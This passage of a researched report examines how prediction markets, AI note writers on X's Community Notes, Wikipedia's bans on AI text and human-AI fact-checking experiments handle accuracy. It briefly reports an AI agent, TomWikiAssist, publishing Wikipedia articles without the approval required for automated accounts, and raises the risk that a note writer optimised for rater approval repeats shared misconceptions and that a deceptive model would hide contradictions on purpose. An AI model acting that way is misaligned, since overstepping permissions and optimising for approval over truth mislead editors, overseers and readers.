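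By then people had traded more than $200 million on the question. "No" was a defensible answer because the jacket was unusual, but the procedure is harder to defend. UMA voters can also own shares in the contract they are judging, and they lose part of their tokens if they vote against the majority, so they have an incentive to guess how others will vote. Community Notes discounts support that comes from one camp, while UMA's system gives more weight to anyone who buys more tokens. Kalshi settles its contracts itself, so traders have to trust the company.

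### What money adds and what it attracts

Insider trading is the hardest case to judge, because it can make prices more accurate. In early January 2026 a new Polymarket account made more than $400,000 by betting about $32,000 that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, would soon lose power. The bettor placed much of the money hours before American forces captured him. If the bettor knew about the operation, the bets moved the price towards the truth, but they could also have warned Maduro, and the bettor took money from people who had no way of knowing. Ordinary traders who expect this have good reason to avoid any question that an official could answer in advance.

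Money gives people a reason to correct mistakes, which volunteers often lack. Manifold's users responded strongly to money even when they could only give it away. In April 2024, Manifold announced that its play money would be worth 90% less when donated to charity. Donations to the most popular charity fund rose more than a hundredfold in the following week, as users rushed to give at the old rate.

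Yet real money may not be necessary for accuracy. Before the price experiment, events with a 40% probability on Manifold's markets had happened about 40% of the time. Rasooly and Rozzi also cite an older comparison of real-money and play-money markets, which concluded that the essential requirement was a motivated and knowledgeable community.

Money is better at attracting large numbers of people, but those people choose what to bet on. Researchers have set up small markets to predict which scientific findings other laboratories could reproduce, a task much closer to fact-checking than predicting football results. But an exchange funded by fees earns more from football, so anyone who wants a forecast on an unpopular question will usually have to pay for it.

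## AI writers in live projects: admitted to Community Notes, barred from Wikipedia

Traders check the questions people want to bet on, whereas an AI note writer, an automated account that proposes Community Notes, needs only some computing to check any post. X admitted the first of these accounts in September 2025, and by June 2026 AI was writing more than half of the notes shown to all users. Editors of the English and German Wikipedias voted in early 2026 to bar most AI-written text.

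### From a flagged post to a rating

X's users start the process by requesting a note on a post or by asking X's chatbot, Grok, in a reply whether the post is true. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how X sorts these posts into four feeds for AI writers. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X.

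The smallest feed gets about 430 posts a day, each with several requests for a note. The typical post is ten hours old when it arrives. The largest feed gets about 24,400 posts a day, and a single question to Grok can put a post in it. Half of those posts are no more than about three hours old, but far fewer of them need a note.

New AI writers must qualify on their 50 most recent trial notes. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for abuse. In a third test, a model predicts whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. Of the 65 accounts that began this process, 32 later submitted notes for rating, and 19 of those are still active.

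X then limits how many notes each AI writer may submit a day according to its hit rate, so a writer that wastes raters' time soon has to submit fewer. The hit rate is the share of a writer's notes that X shows minus the share that raters reject. Notes with too few ratings to judge don't count. If X shows 14 of a writer's 100 notes and raters reject four, the hit rate is 10%, and the writer may submit 50 notes a day. At 20% it may submit 500.

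Li and Bakker published the workings of their own AI writer, which goes through five steps:

1. It combines the post with its images and with any post it quotes or replies to.
2. Grok searches the web and X for evidence, with instructions to look for sources from across the political spectrum.
3. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, decides whether to write a note. It declined 29.0% of posts because they did not seem misleading and 6.9% because the evidence was too thin.
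4. The same model writes the note.
5. Other software checks the links, the length and the wording before submitting it.

Contributors see a label marking the note as AI-written. They rate it like any other note, and the usual bridging algorithm determines whether everyone sees it.

X also runs its own AI writer, the Community Writer, which does more to predict what raters will approve. In four weeks of June 2026, it received 682,889 posts from the largest feed and kept 116,649 that looked likely to end up with a note shown on them. It drafted notes for 76,787 of these and, after other models screened the drafts, submitted notes on 8,981. X showed notes on 946. The program also checks incoming ratings every minute and may delete a note after as few as three ratings if the note seems bound to fail.

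### Better ratings, but fewer shown notes

Li and Bakker ran their AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. The researchers compared the two sets using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. On the usual rating scale from 0 to 1, raters near the political centre scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones.

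But the advantage varied with raters' politics. When Li and Bakker sorted raters into three groups, the estimated lead was 9.8 points among neutral raters and 9.5 among those on the left, but only 1.2 among those on the right. In a model that treats opinion as continuous, the lead also shrinks towards both extremes and becomes a deficit well to the right. Since a note needs support from both left and right, a lead that comes mostly from the centre and left helps less than its average size suggests.

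When people rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave the two notes the same rating in 71.0% of 21,978 comparisons. They preferred the AI note in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%.

The reasons raters ticked help explain the difference. Raters who liked a note praised its sources more often if AI had written it (58.2% against 51.2% for human notes). Raters who disliked a note were less likely to call it argumentative or biased if AI had written it (15.4% against 22.3%). They were about equally likely to call AI and human notes incorrect, so raters seem to have preferred the AI notes more for their tone and sourcing than for their accuracy. Those who disliked AI notes also said more often that the post needed no note (36.6% against 25.7%), in many cases because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

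Yet X showed only 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this to timing. Their AI writer could not see a post until enough users had flagged it, and on posts with both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first. The median human note collected 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, and the algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

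To reduce the effect of timing, the researchers recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. So few ratings remained that only 2.40% of the AI notes and 1.89% of the human notes passed the threshold, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raters slightly preferred the AI notes, but X would not necessarily have shown more of them if they had arrived sooner.

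### Why other counts favour AI

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a report by the American think tank R Street, covers all AI writers instead of one and finds the opposite result. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a later period.

| Source | Period | Notes compared | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
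| Li and Bakker | November 2025–January 2026 | One AI writer and people, on the same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| R Street | September 2025–March 2026 | All AI and human notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | February–May 2026 | All AI and human notes except jointly revised ones | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Miller and colleagues | June 2026 | X's own AI writer | About 9% | – |

The choice of posts probably accounts for much of the disagreement. AI writers receive only posts that users have asked about, which tend to have large audiences and therefore more potential raters. People can write a note on any post, however obscure. On the posts that Li and Bakker's writer chose, X showed 18.02% of the human notes. That is about twice the rate for human notes in general and the same as R Street's rate for AI notes.

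R Street's human total also includes notes arguing that a post was not misleading, which X would never show and AI writers can't submit. These made up 17.6% of the human notes. Without them, the human rate would be at most 10.9%.

Some of the notes counted as human are automated, because the public data identify AI writers only if they use X's official interface. CJR found that an automated account outside that interface, Hilarious Ridge Hoopoe, had written more than 50,000 warnings about deceptive websites in a year. At that pace, it would have written about 7% of the notes that R Street counted as human.

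The same problems affect R Street's comparison of how much rating work AI and human notes take. Raters gave 304 ratings for every AI note that X showed and 908 for every human note it showed. AI notes were twice as likely to be shown and averaged 55 ratings each, against 81 for human notes. But a human note may not need 81 ratings, because notes that arrive early collect more and ratings keep coming in after X has shown a note.

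R Street argues that many more AI notes deserve to be shown. Among AI notes that got a verdict, 88.8% were rated helpful, compared with 68.5% of human notes. If another 7,040 AI notes that lacked ratings had done equally well, X would have shown 6,193 more, roughly double the actual number. This estimate is optimistic, because the notes that attract enough ratings are probably better, or on easier subjects, than those that don't.

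AI notes also did better on divisive subjects in R Street's data, where X showed 15.8% of AI notes on politics and 5.7% of human ones. Again, the AI and human notes were on different posts. AI notes also still need agreement among raters. In 2026 Elon Musk and right-wing influencers spread claims that officials had rigged the vote count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials all disputed the claims. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that both people and AI writers proposed notes, but none passed.

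The AI rate was low in June partly because X's writer had expanded into larger feeds, where fewer posts need a note. X showed notes on 8% to 11% of the posts its writer had written about from each of the four feeds. Some notes from late June had also had little time to collect ratings. An AI writer can achieve a high rate more easily by picking only the most obvious cases, so the rate can fall while the number of useful notes rises.

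Miller and colleagues report that X was showing 86.0% more notes a day in September 2026 than just before it admitted AI writers. This figure combines notes by people and AI, so it doesn't measure AI's share or cleanly estimate AI's effect. X also began approving some notes on fewer ratings in late 2025, which could also have raised the number shown.

### Have AI writers displaced people?

AI's share of the notes shown on X grew slowly at first. CJR put it at 5–10% in autumn 2025, and Indicator put it at 11% in December and about 18% in early January. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes shown, according to Indicator. In June, X's own AI writer alone wrote 52% of the notes shown and 41% of all notes proposed. R Street had expected AI to write 10–20% of proposed notes by the middle of the year.

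R Street concluded that AI was supplementing human work, because people were still writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month. But its data end in March, before AI wrote half of the notes shown.

Miller and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the June data. Among posts with a shown note, 42% had no note from a person, and 30% had none from an AI writer. They infer that people saw the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write another. But if someone would otherwise have written a note on that post, the AI note replaced theirs. Where X's writer and another writer had both proposed a note, X's writer had the earliest surviving one on 60% of posts.

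X's figures also allow a rough estimate of how other writers' notes fared. In four weeks of June, X's writer submitted notes on about 40,000 posts, and X showed notes on about 3,600 of them. If these were 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of all shown notes, other writers proposed about 58,000 notes and had about 3,400 shown. In an average four weeks of the period R Street studied, people proposed about 54,000 notes and had about 4,800 shown.

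Other contributors therefore seem to have written about as much as before, but X showed roughly 30% fewer of their notes. The drop for human writers was probably larger, because the June figures for "other writers" include the remaining AI accounts. Late verdicts can't explain much of the drop, since nine in ten verdicts in R Street's data came within about two days.

AI writers may be taking the posts on which raters agree most easily, which would explain this pattern. But it could also have other causes, because the share of notes that X shows was already falling before AI arrived. Indicator reported in 2025 that the number of people writing notes had also fallen for most of that year. AI did not start this decline, but it now makes the decline harder to see because the total number of shown notes keeps rising.

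People may also be using AI without saying so. In Li and Bakker's data, 2.6% of the human notes linked to an answer from Grok, compared with 0.4% of the notes by their AI writer.

AI and human writers don't do quite the same work, so losing the humans would matter. Li and Bakker's AI writer had its largest lead on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful. It had little or no lead on posts about AI-generated images and video, because it lacked tools such as reverse image search. R Street credits AI with a natural advantage at detecting manipulated media, since AI writers applied that label in 39.4% of their notes and people in 13.3%. But those percentages don't measure accuracy, and Li and Bakker's result gives reason to doubt the advantage.

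New events are difficult for AI writers too. CJR found one draft, written during Donald Trump's second term, that placed the end of his presidency in January 2021. Raters did not approve it.

### Who runs the AI accounts

In November 2025, the contributor with the most notes shown on X was an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle, which had also written the false note about the Boston protest. X had shown 174 of the account's 1,143 notes (15%), according to Indicator. The leading human contributor had 105 of 443 notes shown (24%).

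DiResta reported in October 2026 that X itself ran the six dominant AI writer accounts on Community Notes. Miller and colleagues had acknowledged a month earlier that the Community Writer uses several accounts, so counting accounts makes Community Notes look less concentrated than it is. Outsiders had at first thought AI note writing was a project of enthusiasts. Indicator wrote in May 2026 that power over Community Notes was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers", and R Street described the most productive AI writers as the work of small operators, although it could not identify who ran the accounts.

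X argues that its AI writer gets no special treatment. The writer uses the same feeds as its competitors and has to meet the same quotas, and its code is public. Keith Coleman, who runs the product at X and co-wrote the company's paper, told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers". X still can't publish a note unless raters with different views approve it.

But raters can judge only the notes that get submitted. A company that writes half of the shown notes greatly influences which posts get corrected and which sources the corrections cite. If its AI writer checked one party's claims more often than the other's, each note could still be fair and get a high score, and the bridging algorithm would not detect the imbalance. X would also leave a large gap in coverage if it switched the program off.

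Training X's writer on past ratings creates another risk. X trained one of its two writing models on notes that contributors had found helpful, and trained a separate kind of model to reject drafts that raters probably wouldn't approve. This is a sensible way to save raters' time, but where both camps share a misconception, the training would reward notes that repeat it. High approval is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy for AI notes than for notes that weren't optimised for approval.

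Independent operators have a harder time. DiResta built an AI writer that drafts notes on claims about American elections. It uses several models that check one another's work, and she approves each note before submitting it. Many state and local government websites block bots, so her program often has to wait until a journalist repeats what an official has already published. Officials also post explanations on X, but reading those automatically costs money.

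### Notes that people help to revise

In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes to combine AI's speed with people's knowledge. An experienced contributor flags a post, and Grok drafts a note. Other contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes in their own words. Grok then selects which suggestions to use and may write a new version, which contributors also rate.

De and colleagues studied all 19,146 versions written on 10,600 posts by May 5. They checked GPT-5.5's labels against those of two researchers, then used it to sort the suggestions by type. About 40% of the suggestions challenged a claim, 21% concerned whether the post needed a note, and 5% objected to AI's involvement. Grok adopted 38% of the suggestions that criticised a source, but only 4% of the objections to AI.

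The final version of a note scored higher on average than the first, and notes with more revisions improved more. Gains were larger after feedback from frequent raters and smaller after feedback from people with extreme political positions. But some of the improvement may be chance. Grok is most likely to replace badly rated notes, and a note that scored low by chance will tend to be followed by one that scores higher, even if the text is no better.

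X showed the public only 1.8% of these note versions, or about 345. This percentage makes the system look worse than it is because one post can have many versions, but even if every shown version was on a different post, only about 3% of the posts got a note.

A shortage of raters is the most obvious reason. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for the median ordinary AI note and 23 for the median human note. Miller and colleagues say a note effectively needs at least ten ratings to be shown. Raters also have to rate each revision anew, and only 41% of those who rated a first version rated the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying some earlier ratings forward, using people who rated both versions to estimate how the others would have changed their ratings.

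Collaborative notes may still be useful on posts where nobody else has written a note. On 76.5% of the posts with a collaborative note, no person or other AI writer had proposed one. The researchers could not tell whether these posts were harder to check or less noticed.

### Wikipedia's bans

Wikipedia had no comparable vote on AI text before readers saw it, so its editors first made the text easier to remove. In August 2025, English Wikipedia allowed administrators to delete an article without the usual week of discussion if it had clearly come from a chatbot and nobody had reviewed it. Signs include a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user and references to books or papers that do not exist.

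These signs catch people who paste in a chatbot's answer without reading it. An AI agent poses a different problem because it can find subjects, write articles and publish them by itself. In early 2026, editors blocked an agent called TomWikiAssist, which had been writing articles on English Wikipedia without the approval the site requires for automated accounts.

German Wikipedia's editors voted 208 to 108 in February 2026 to bar AI-generated content. In March, English Wikipedia barred editors from using large language models to write or rewrite articles. Reports give the count as either 44 to 2 or 40 to 2 in favor. Far fewer people took part than in the German vote, so the near-unanimity may reflect who participated more than what editors in general think.

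English Wikipedia's rule has two exceptions. Editors may ask an AI for basic corrections to their own writing, as long as they review the changes and the AI adds no content. They may also use AI to translate articles from other language editions, provided they know both languages well enough to check the result. In both cases the editor can compare the AI's version with an existing text, which makes errors much easier to find.

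Enforcing the rule depends on editors noticing AI text, because an article's history records what someone added but not how they wrote it. Under the rule, editors should not punish anyone for style alone, since some people naturally write like a chatbot, and should also consider whether the text follows Wikipedia's policies on sources and neutrality. An editor who secretly uses AI and checks every claim will probably escape detection, but will also have done most of the work the rule is meant to protect.

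The Wikimedia Foundation has left these decisions to the volunteers. Its AI strategy, published in 2025, favours tools that take over tedious tasks and leave editorial judgement to people. In June 2025 the foundation paused a test of AI-written summaries at the top of articles after many editors objected.

A ban on AI text cannot stop readers from getting answers from AI elsewhere. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation announced that human page views had fallen by about 8% compared with the same months of 2024. It had just improved its bot detection after finding that some apparently human traffic was automated. The foundation blamed the decline on search engines that answer questions directly, often with text based on Wikipedia, and on young people's use of social video.

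A comparison of two years can't separate these causes or rule out others. The loss is also far smaller than Stack Overflow's. But Wikipedia recruits its editors from its readers, and a person who reads an AI summary of an article doesn't see the edit button. Even a modest loss of readers could therefore reduce the number of people who check articles, including those who look for AI text.

### Why opposite choices can both make sense

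AI text is far less risky for X than for Wikipedia because most users never see a Community Note that nobody has reviewed, while a Wikipedia edit stays visible even if nobody reviews it. Community Notes contributors can still spread a bad draft through screenshots.

Notes are also much shorter than articles. Those by Li and Bakker's AI writer averaged 36 words and one or two links, so a rater can form an opinion quickly. If an AI-written article cites 40 sources and an editor needs three minutes to check each one, checking them all takes two hours. Even if the editor finds that most of the article is sound, the rest still has to be checked.

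Community Notes doesn't save human time overall. X collects 304 ratings for every AI note it shows, including the ratings spent on notes that fail. If a rating takes a minute and a half, as R Street assumes, each AI note shown takes 7.6 hours of human time. X can sustain this because hundreds of people each give a minute or two, whereas the two hours on Wikipedia usually fall to one volunteer who would rather be writing.

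X can also measure an AI writer's record and cut its quota when raters stop approving its notes. Wikipedia has no score for each edit, and its editors often cannot tell which edits involve AI. It relies instead on a general ban, which excludes some good text but which editors can apply without first checking every claim. Wikipedia could probably admit AI writers on terms closer to X's if it held their work as drafts until people approved it, but it would then need many more reviewers.

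How well Wikipedia's ban works can affect the accuracy of Community Notes. Li and Bakker's AI writer cited Wikipedia in 7.2% of its notes, more than any other site except Reuters. If a false AI-written claim survived in a Wikipedia article, an AI writer could cite it as evidence, and a rater who followed the link would find a source that appeared to support the note.

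## Controlled experiments on people and AI checking facts together

Raters on X slightly preferred an AI writer's notes to human ones, but their ratings measured approval, not accuracy. Experimenters can test whether AI makes people better at checking facts by using claims they already know to be true or false. They hope to find complementarity, in which people and AI together judge more accurately than either does alone. Over-reliance (accepting an AI's judgement when it is wrong) and under-use (rejecting it when it is right) can both prevent this.

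*Confirmation bias* cites a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

An AI that checks facts better than people overall may still do worse than them on the cases it is unsure about. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used this to divide the work between people and AI. The Google DeepMind team took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had rated each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the truth. The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to search the web and quote evidence. The human checkers were 475 people from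 Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay.

The method, confidence-based routing, has four steps:

1. The AI checks a sentence 50 times, and a program discards any badly formatted results.
2. The most common verdict becomes the AI's answer, and the share of results that agree with it becomes its confidence. If 30 of 40 usable results say "accurate", the confidence is 75%.
3. If the confidence is above 62%, the AI's answer stands.
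4. If it is 62% or lower, several people check the sentence separately and the majority decides.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the AI is confident about 800 of 1,000 sentences and unsure about the other 200.

| Invented example | Right when the AI is confident (of 800) | Right when the AI is unsure (of 200) | Total right (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 760 | 110 | 870 |
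| People alone | 640 | 140 | 780 |
| Routing | 760 (by the AI) | 140 (by people) | 900 |

Routing does best here because people are better than the AI on the 200 sentences they receive, even though they are worse overall. If they got only 100 of those right, routing would get 860 right in total, fewer than the AI alone.

In the real experiment, the AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and individual participants on 75.1%. The AI was unsure about 280 sentences and got 60.5% of them right, while people got 71.3% right by majority vote. Routing those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain could be smaller on new ones, but routing also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds.

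### Evidence helps more than verdicts

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences where its confidence was low. They divided participants into ten groups of about 72 people and gave nine groups different parts of the AI's work. The table compares three of the groups. The 45% figure follows from the other two in its row.

| What participants saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
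|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict gained about 15 points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. Overall, they did not do significantly better than people without help. They over-relied on the AI despite a bonus for accuracy and warnings in several places in the interface that it could be mistaken.

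Evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The evidence consisted of word-for-word quotations from web pages, so it could be useful even if the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

When the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw only this evidence, routing reached 91.3%. But this round was open to people who had taken part before, and practice made a large difference. In a later round with practised raters, routing reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with the evidence. Practice may explain much of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. The AI's full output, including its confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

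This is a concern for Community Notes, where the busiest 10% of raters give most of the ratings. Help that works for a newcomer may be useless or harmful to these frequent raters.

Combining people's votes improved accuracy more than showing them evidence did. In the round that reached 91.3%, individuals got 75.1% of the uncertain sentences right, while the majority vote got 84.5% right. Volunteer projects already combine judgements this way, and experiments that test people one at a time don't measure the benefit.

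Newer models outperform Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the best threshold and the share of sentences left to people would now be different. People's tendency to follow a wrong verdict depends less on the model. A stronger AI would give fewer wrong verdicts, but its explanations for them might be more convincing.

### When people trust themselves too much

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people give AI predictions too little weight. They ran the experiments in July and September 2024 and revised the paper in August 2026. Participants from Prolific judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance to win $20. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, supplied a probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these probabilities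 so that, for example, about 80% of the statements given an 80% chance of being true were true.

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability estimate. They were right 73.5% of the time, about as often as the AI (73.3%), but their accuracy depended heavily on how confident the AI was. When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When the AI was confident, they would have done better to agree with it.

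People also made less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. This drop in effort reduced accuracy only slightly. Overconfidence was a larger problem. When participants said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while removing their distrust of the AI would add only 0.1 points.

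To find the best division of work, the researchers estimated V(x), the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing the AI's probability x that it is true. An AI deciding alone would call the statement true if x is above 50% and false if it is below, so its chance of being right is the larger of x and 1 − x. A person should decide only when V(x) is higher than that.

When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time and the AI 50%. At 81%, people were right about 79% of the time, slightly less often than the AI. People and the AI were equally accurate at 33% and 69%, so the best policy is to let people decide between those two values, with the AI's probability in front of them, and to let the AI decide outside that range.

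The second stage tested this policy and several others on new participants.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, always shown the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people shown its probability | 74.9% |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Nearly all of the benefit came from choosing who should decide, rather than from showing people the AI's probability. The best policy also cut human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20, averaged over all statements. For a project short of raters, this saving could matter more than the extra accuracy.

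### Can people rely on AI too much and too little?

The two experiments seem to contradict each other because they measured different things. Jain and colleagues looked for over-reliance in the cases where the AI was wrong. Anyone who gives an AI's verdict any weight will do worse in those cases, even if they give it the right amount. Similarly, a weather forecast that is right 90% of the time is worth following, even though it will mislead people on the other days. The loss when the AI is wrong is therefore a problem only if it exceeds the gain when the AI is right.

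The studies also used different cases. Jain and colleagues showed people verdicts the AI was unsure about, which deserved little weight. Agarwal and colleagues found that under-using the AI did the most harm when it was confident and usually right. Participants in the Agarwal study saw only a probability, without an explanation, and learned the correct answer after each statement. People may well rely too much on an AI that gives a persuasive explanation and too little on one that gives only a number.

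Both experiments support letting the AI decide the cases where it is reliably confident, so that people cannot wrongly overrule it, and leaving the rest to people. In those remaining cases, people need evidence more than they need the AI's verdict.

The type of person may matter too. In an earlier study, Agarwal and other colleagues found that professional radiologists gave too little weight to AI because they distrusted it, not because they were overconfident. For the amateurs in the fact-checking experiment, the problem was overconfidence rather than distrust. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better but be warier of outside advice. Community Notes contributors are amateurs, though some have years of practice, and nobody has run the same test on them.

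### How much a stronger model changes

GPT-4o was a leading model in mid-2024, but better ones have replaced it, so Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation on 5,000 of the statements with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. With web access, Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best policy would still send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but it would improve on Sol's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. If people made every decision after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%, because people give the AI's advice too little weight, and this lowers accuracy more when the advice is better.

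These are estimates, because the researchers combined Sol's answers with the behaviour of the 2024 participants. People who have since grown used to better AI might follow it more closely.

The official answers also contain mistakes. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the official answer was incorrect or ambiguous in 12. If that proportion held for all of them, Sol's real accuracy would be around 95%. A sample of 20 is too small to rely on, but it suggests that there may be even less room for human improvement than the estimate implies.

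### Growing surer of a wrong answer

Checking an AI's answer against the web can make people more confident in a wrong answer. *Confirmation bias*, presented at the AAAI conference in January 2026, links this to people's tendency to look for and believe information that supports what they already think.

Its main experiment had 106 freelancers in Britain answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered surgery, two areas of law and translation into Lojban, an invented language, so most participants could not rely on what they already knew. For each question, they saw an answer and an explanation from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and earned $17.50 per question.

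GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and the people checking its answers were right on 74%. After doing research, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. Some participants could earn another $15 for each correct answer, but they also became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

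Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. Their accuracy was 73%, no better than the other half's. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to help a non-expert.

Ten other people answered the same questions using web search alone and got 73% right. Two of them scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. With so few people, this could be luck or unusual skill, but it fits the idea that seeing an answer first can limit a good researcher.

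Confirmation bias may be only part of the explanation. GPT-4 learned from the web, so the questions it got wrong may be ones where a quick search also turns up misleading pages. To separate the two causes, an experiment would have to let some people search before seeing GPT-4's answer, then compare their confidence on the questions it got wrong with that of people who saw the answer first.

A smaller experiment in the same paper used GPT-3.5, an even older model. Each of 192 people discussed four questions with it, one of which it had got wrong when the researchers asked it directly. Their final answers were 71% accurate, below the model's 75%. They reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of those 72, they had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. This skill depends on the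 model being weak, because a stronger one may make its mistakes consistently, and a deceptive one would avoid contradictions on purpose.

The paper also weakens an earlier, more hopeful result. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. In the new analysis, participants who had longer conversations with the chatbot were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. Many participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. That is sensible, but it will help less as AI becomes able to answer more of the questions that people can.

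### Two AIs arguing opposite sides

If one AI's answer anchors people, a second AI could argue against it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using subjects on which people already hold strong views. For the COVID-19 part, they chose 68 people from Prolific, half with mainstream views about the disease and half sceptical of those views. These judges assessed claims such as that homemade masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks.

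In a debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another that it was false. They argued for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either of them. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side. Each condition had 448 sessions of about 11 minutes.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
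|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate's ten-point advantage was statistically significant overall, but its 4.7-point advantage among sceptics was not. In the final version of the study, presented at the NeurIPS conference, Rahman and colleagues added climate claims. Across both subjects, debate did 4 to 10 points better than consultancy.

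Much of this advantage arises because the consultant argued for the wrong side about half the time, far more often than a good AI would be wrong if it gave its own view. When the consultant argued against judges who had started out right, only 49% of them still had the right answer at the end. The experiment therefore shows that debate protects people from a persuasive but unreliable adviser, but not that it works better than an ordinary AI answer or 11 minutes of reading the same sources.

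Debate also made the judges' confidence more accurate. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, where lower is better. Judges were still too confident after debate, but after consultancy they scored worse than if they had always claimed 50% confidence, which would have scored 0.25.

On these claims, the sceptics began only two to four points behind the mainstream judges. The result is encouraging for using debate to help people with different beliefs judge specific facts, but it provides little evidence on whether debate can settle a dispute in which one side starts much further from the truth.

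Other tests of debate found less benefit. Jain and colleagues gave one of their ten groups a one-round debate, and its participants were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 67.3% without help, a difference that was not significant. The AI had not been trained to argue both sides, and participants had twice as much text to read as any other group, so some may have ignored it. In the experiment with GPT-3.5, people who saw arguments for both answers did no better overall, but they did do better on the questions where the model had been wrong.

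In tests on coding and reasoning, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Debaters chose their own answers, so both could be wrong, and judges then tended to accept whatever sounded plausible. When debaters take opposite sides of a true-or-false claim, one of them must be right. Community Notes are closer to the harder setup in these tests, because two proposed notes on the same post can both be wrong.

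### Routing across many kinds of task

Routing works only if the AI's confidence identifies the cases where people would do better. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a 2026 follow-up by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, tested this on 1,886 questions from nine sources. The questions covered factual knowledge, reading long texts, expert-level science and spotting deception. More than 420 people from Prolific answered them, as did GPT-5-mini.

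On the 952 questions in the main test, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. Routing reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over GPT-5-mini, or about four questions. The experiment was too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing could have gained no more than that. The actual routing achieved about a twentieth of the possible gain, because GPT-5-mini was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Better routing might have helped there, because people slightly outperformed the AI in one of the three deception tests, and people and AI tended to make different mistakes in two of them.

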